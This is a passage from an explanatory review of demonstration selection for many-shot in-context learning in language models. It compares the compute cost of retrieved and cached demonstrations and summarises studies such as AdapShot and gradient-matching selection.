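c(s + t) + (s + t)²

because every new token attends to the stored text and to the other new tokens. For a simple example, let each demonstration and the query have the same length, which counts as one unit.

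| Prompt | 50 demonstrations | 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| All chosen for the query | 51² = 2,601 | 201² = 40,401 |
| 20 chosen, the rest stored | 30 × 21 + 21² = 1,071 | 180 × 21 + 21² = 4,221 |
| All stored | 50 × 1 + 1² = 51 | 200 × 1 + 1² = 201 |

Choosing all 200 demonstrations for each query takes an estimated 200 times as much attention computation as storing them all. The difference in total running time will usually be smaller, because attention is only part of the computation.

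Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, timed Llama-3.1-8B with two kinds of prompt on five classification datasets. One contained a fixed set of 2,400 to 3,450 demonstrations, or about 90,000 tokens. The other contained the 30% of those demonstrations that BM25 ranked highest for each query. Both averaged 91% accuracy, but once the fixed set was processed and stored, each query took 6% as long as it did with retrieval. Preparing the fixed set took 6.5 times as long as preparing for retrieval, and storing it required about 11 gigabytes of memory.

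Storage also changes the comparison between 50 retrieved and 250 random demonstrations. The retrieved prompt is a fifth as long, but by the formula above it takes 2,601 units of computation per query, while the stored prompt takes 251. Processing the 250 demonstrations once takes another 62,500 units (250²), so the fixed set takes less computation in total from the 27th query on. Retrieval takes less when there are only a few queries or when the model's provider doesn't offer storage.

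Some methods try to keep the benefits of both. Xiao, Li and colleagues also stored the demonstrations in groups of 50 and retrieved whole groups, which reduced the time per query to 5.3% of that for ordinary retrieval, with an average accuracy of 90%. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, store each demonstration separately and rank them all by how strongly the query attends to them. They add demonstrations in that order and ask the model whether it is confident enough to answer. They stop when the entropy (uncertainty) of its yes-or-no reply is low:

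H = −p(yes) log p(yes) − p(no) log p(no)

With natural logarithms, H is 0.69 when both replies are equally likely and 0.06 when either "yes" or "no" has a probability of 99%. This rule can therefore stop when the model gives a high probability to "no", the reply that it can't answer.

With Qwen2.5-7B, AdapShot scored 82.5% on QNLI, while a standard prompt scored 78.0% with 256 demonstrations and 66.7% with 1,024. AdapShot changes both the number of demonstrations and how they are chosen, so the gain can't be credited to similarity alone. With no demonstrations, the model scored only 20.3% on this yes-or-no task, far below chance, so part of the improvement probably comes from learning the answer format. With Llama 3.2 3B, AdapShot scored 51.2% on QNLI, while a standard prompt with 512 demonstrations scored 57.9%.

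Searching for a good set of demonstrations takes extra compute, because a language model may have to read many candidate prompts. *Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (2026) reduces this compute by training state space models, which process long texts more efficiently than transformers, to replace the language model during the search.

Experiments with long prompts are also expensive. Lu and colleagues spent more than $30,000 on theirs, about three quarters of it on prompts with at least 500 demonstrations. The cost may be one reason none of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026.

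### Adding a few similar examples to a fixed set

Golchin and colleagues tested the mixed prompt from the cost example, which adds the 20 demonstrations most similar to the query to a stored random set. In a second version, they selected the stored part by clustering the test queries and finding pool examples near the centre of each cluster. This version needs a batch of queries in advance. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 to 200 demonstrations on four tasks:

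- ANLI, deciding how two statements are logically related
- TREC, sorting questions into 50 types
- GSM Plus, solving altered school maths problems
- MetaTool, choosing the right software tool for a request

Both mixed prompts matched or beat choosing every demonstration by similarity. They took about half as much computation with 50 demonstrations and a tenth as much with 200, in line with the table above. Golchin and colleagues describe the computation as similar to that of a fully stored prompt, because both grow in proportion to the stored text. In the example with 200 demonstrations, however, the mixed prompt still takes 21 times as much computation as the fully stored one.

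The best mix of similar and random demonstrations depended on the task. On TREC, accuracy with similar demonstrations hardly rose after the first 50, while accuracy with random ones was still improving at 200. On MetaTool, similar demonstrations were no better than no demonstrations, but random ones helped, and mixing the two did better than random selection alone. The first few similar demonstrations may therefore provide most of the benefit of similarity, while the rest of the prompt shows more of the task.

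Golchin and colleagues also tested pools of only 100 examples, using three BIG-Bench Hard tasks. The baseline prompt contained the whole pool, including every similar example. The mixed prompts also had 100 demonstrations, but repeated some of the similar ones and left out some of the others. With the best proportion of similar demonstrations, accuracy was about 3 to 6% higher than with the whole pool. This suggests that giving similar examples more weight can help even when they are already in the prompt. But each task had only 150 test questions, which gives a sampling error of about 4 points, and picking the best of several proportions makes the gain look larger.

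The fixed part of the prompt can also be chosen deliberately. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) choose one set for all queries. They train a few vectors that represent the task in a small model and record how each pool example would change them. They then look for a set whose average effect on the vectors is close to that of the whole pool. With 128 demonstrations, this method averaged 58.9 on nine datasets for Llama 3 70B and 58.1 for Qwen2.5 72B, compared with 54.0 and 53.2 for random selection. Since the set is the same for every query, resemblance to individual queries can't explain these gains.

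This kind of selection also tended to matter less in longer prompts. On MNLI, the gain for Qwen2.5 72B fell from 15.7 points with 128 demonstrations to 3.9 with 1,024. On two tasks that involve writing programs or breaking questions into steps, the gain fell to less than 0.2 points. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it rose from 1.1 to 1.5. When Zhang, Li and colleagues added four demonstrations similar to the query to the 128 fixed ones, scores improved further on most datasets.
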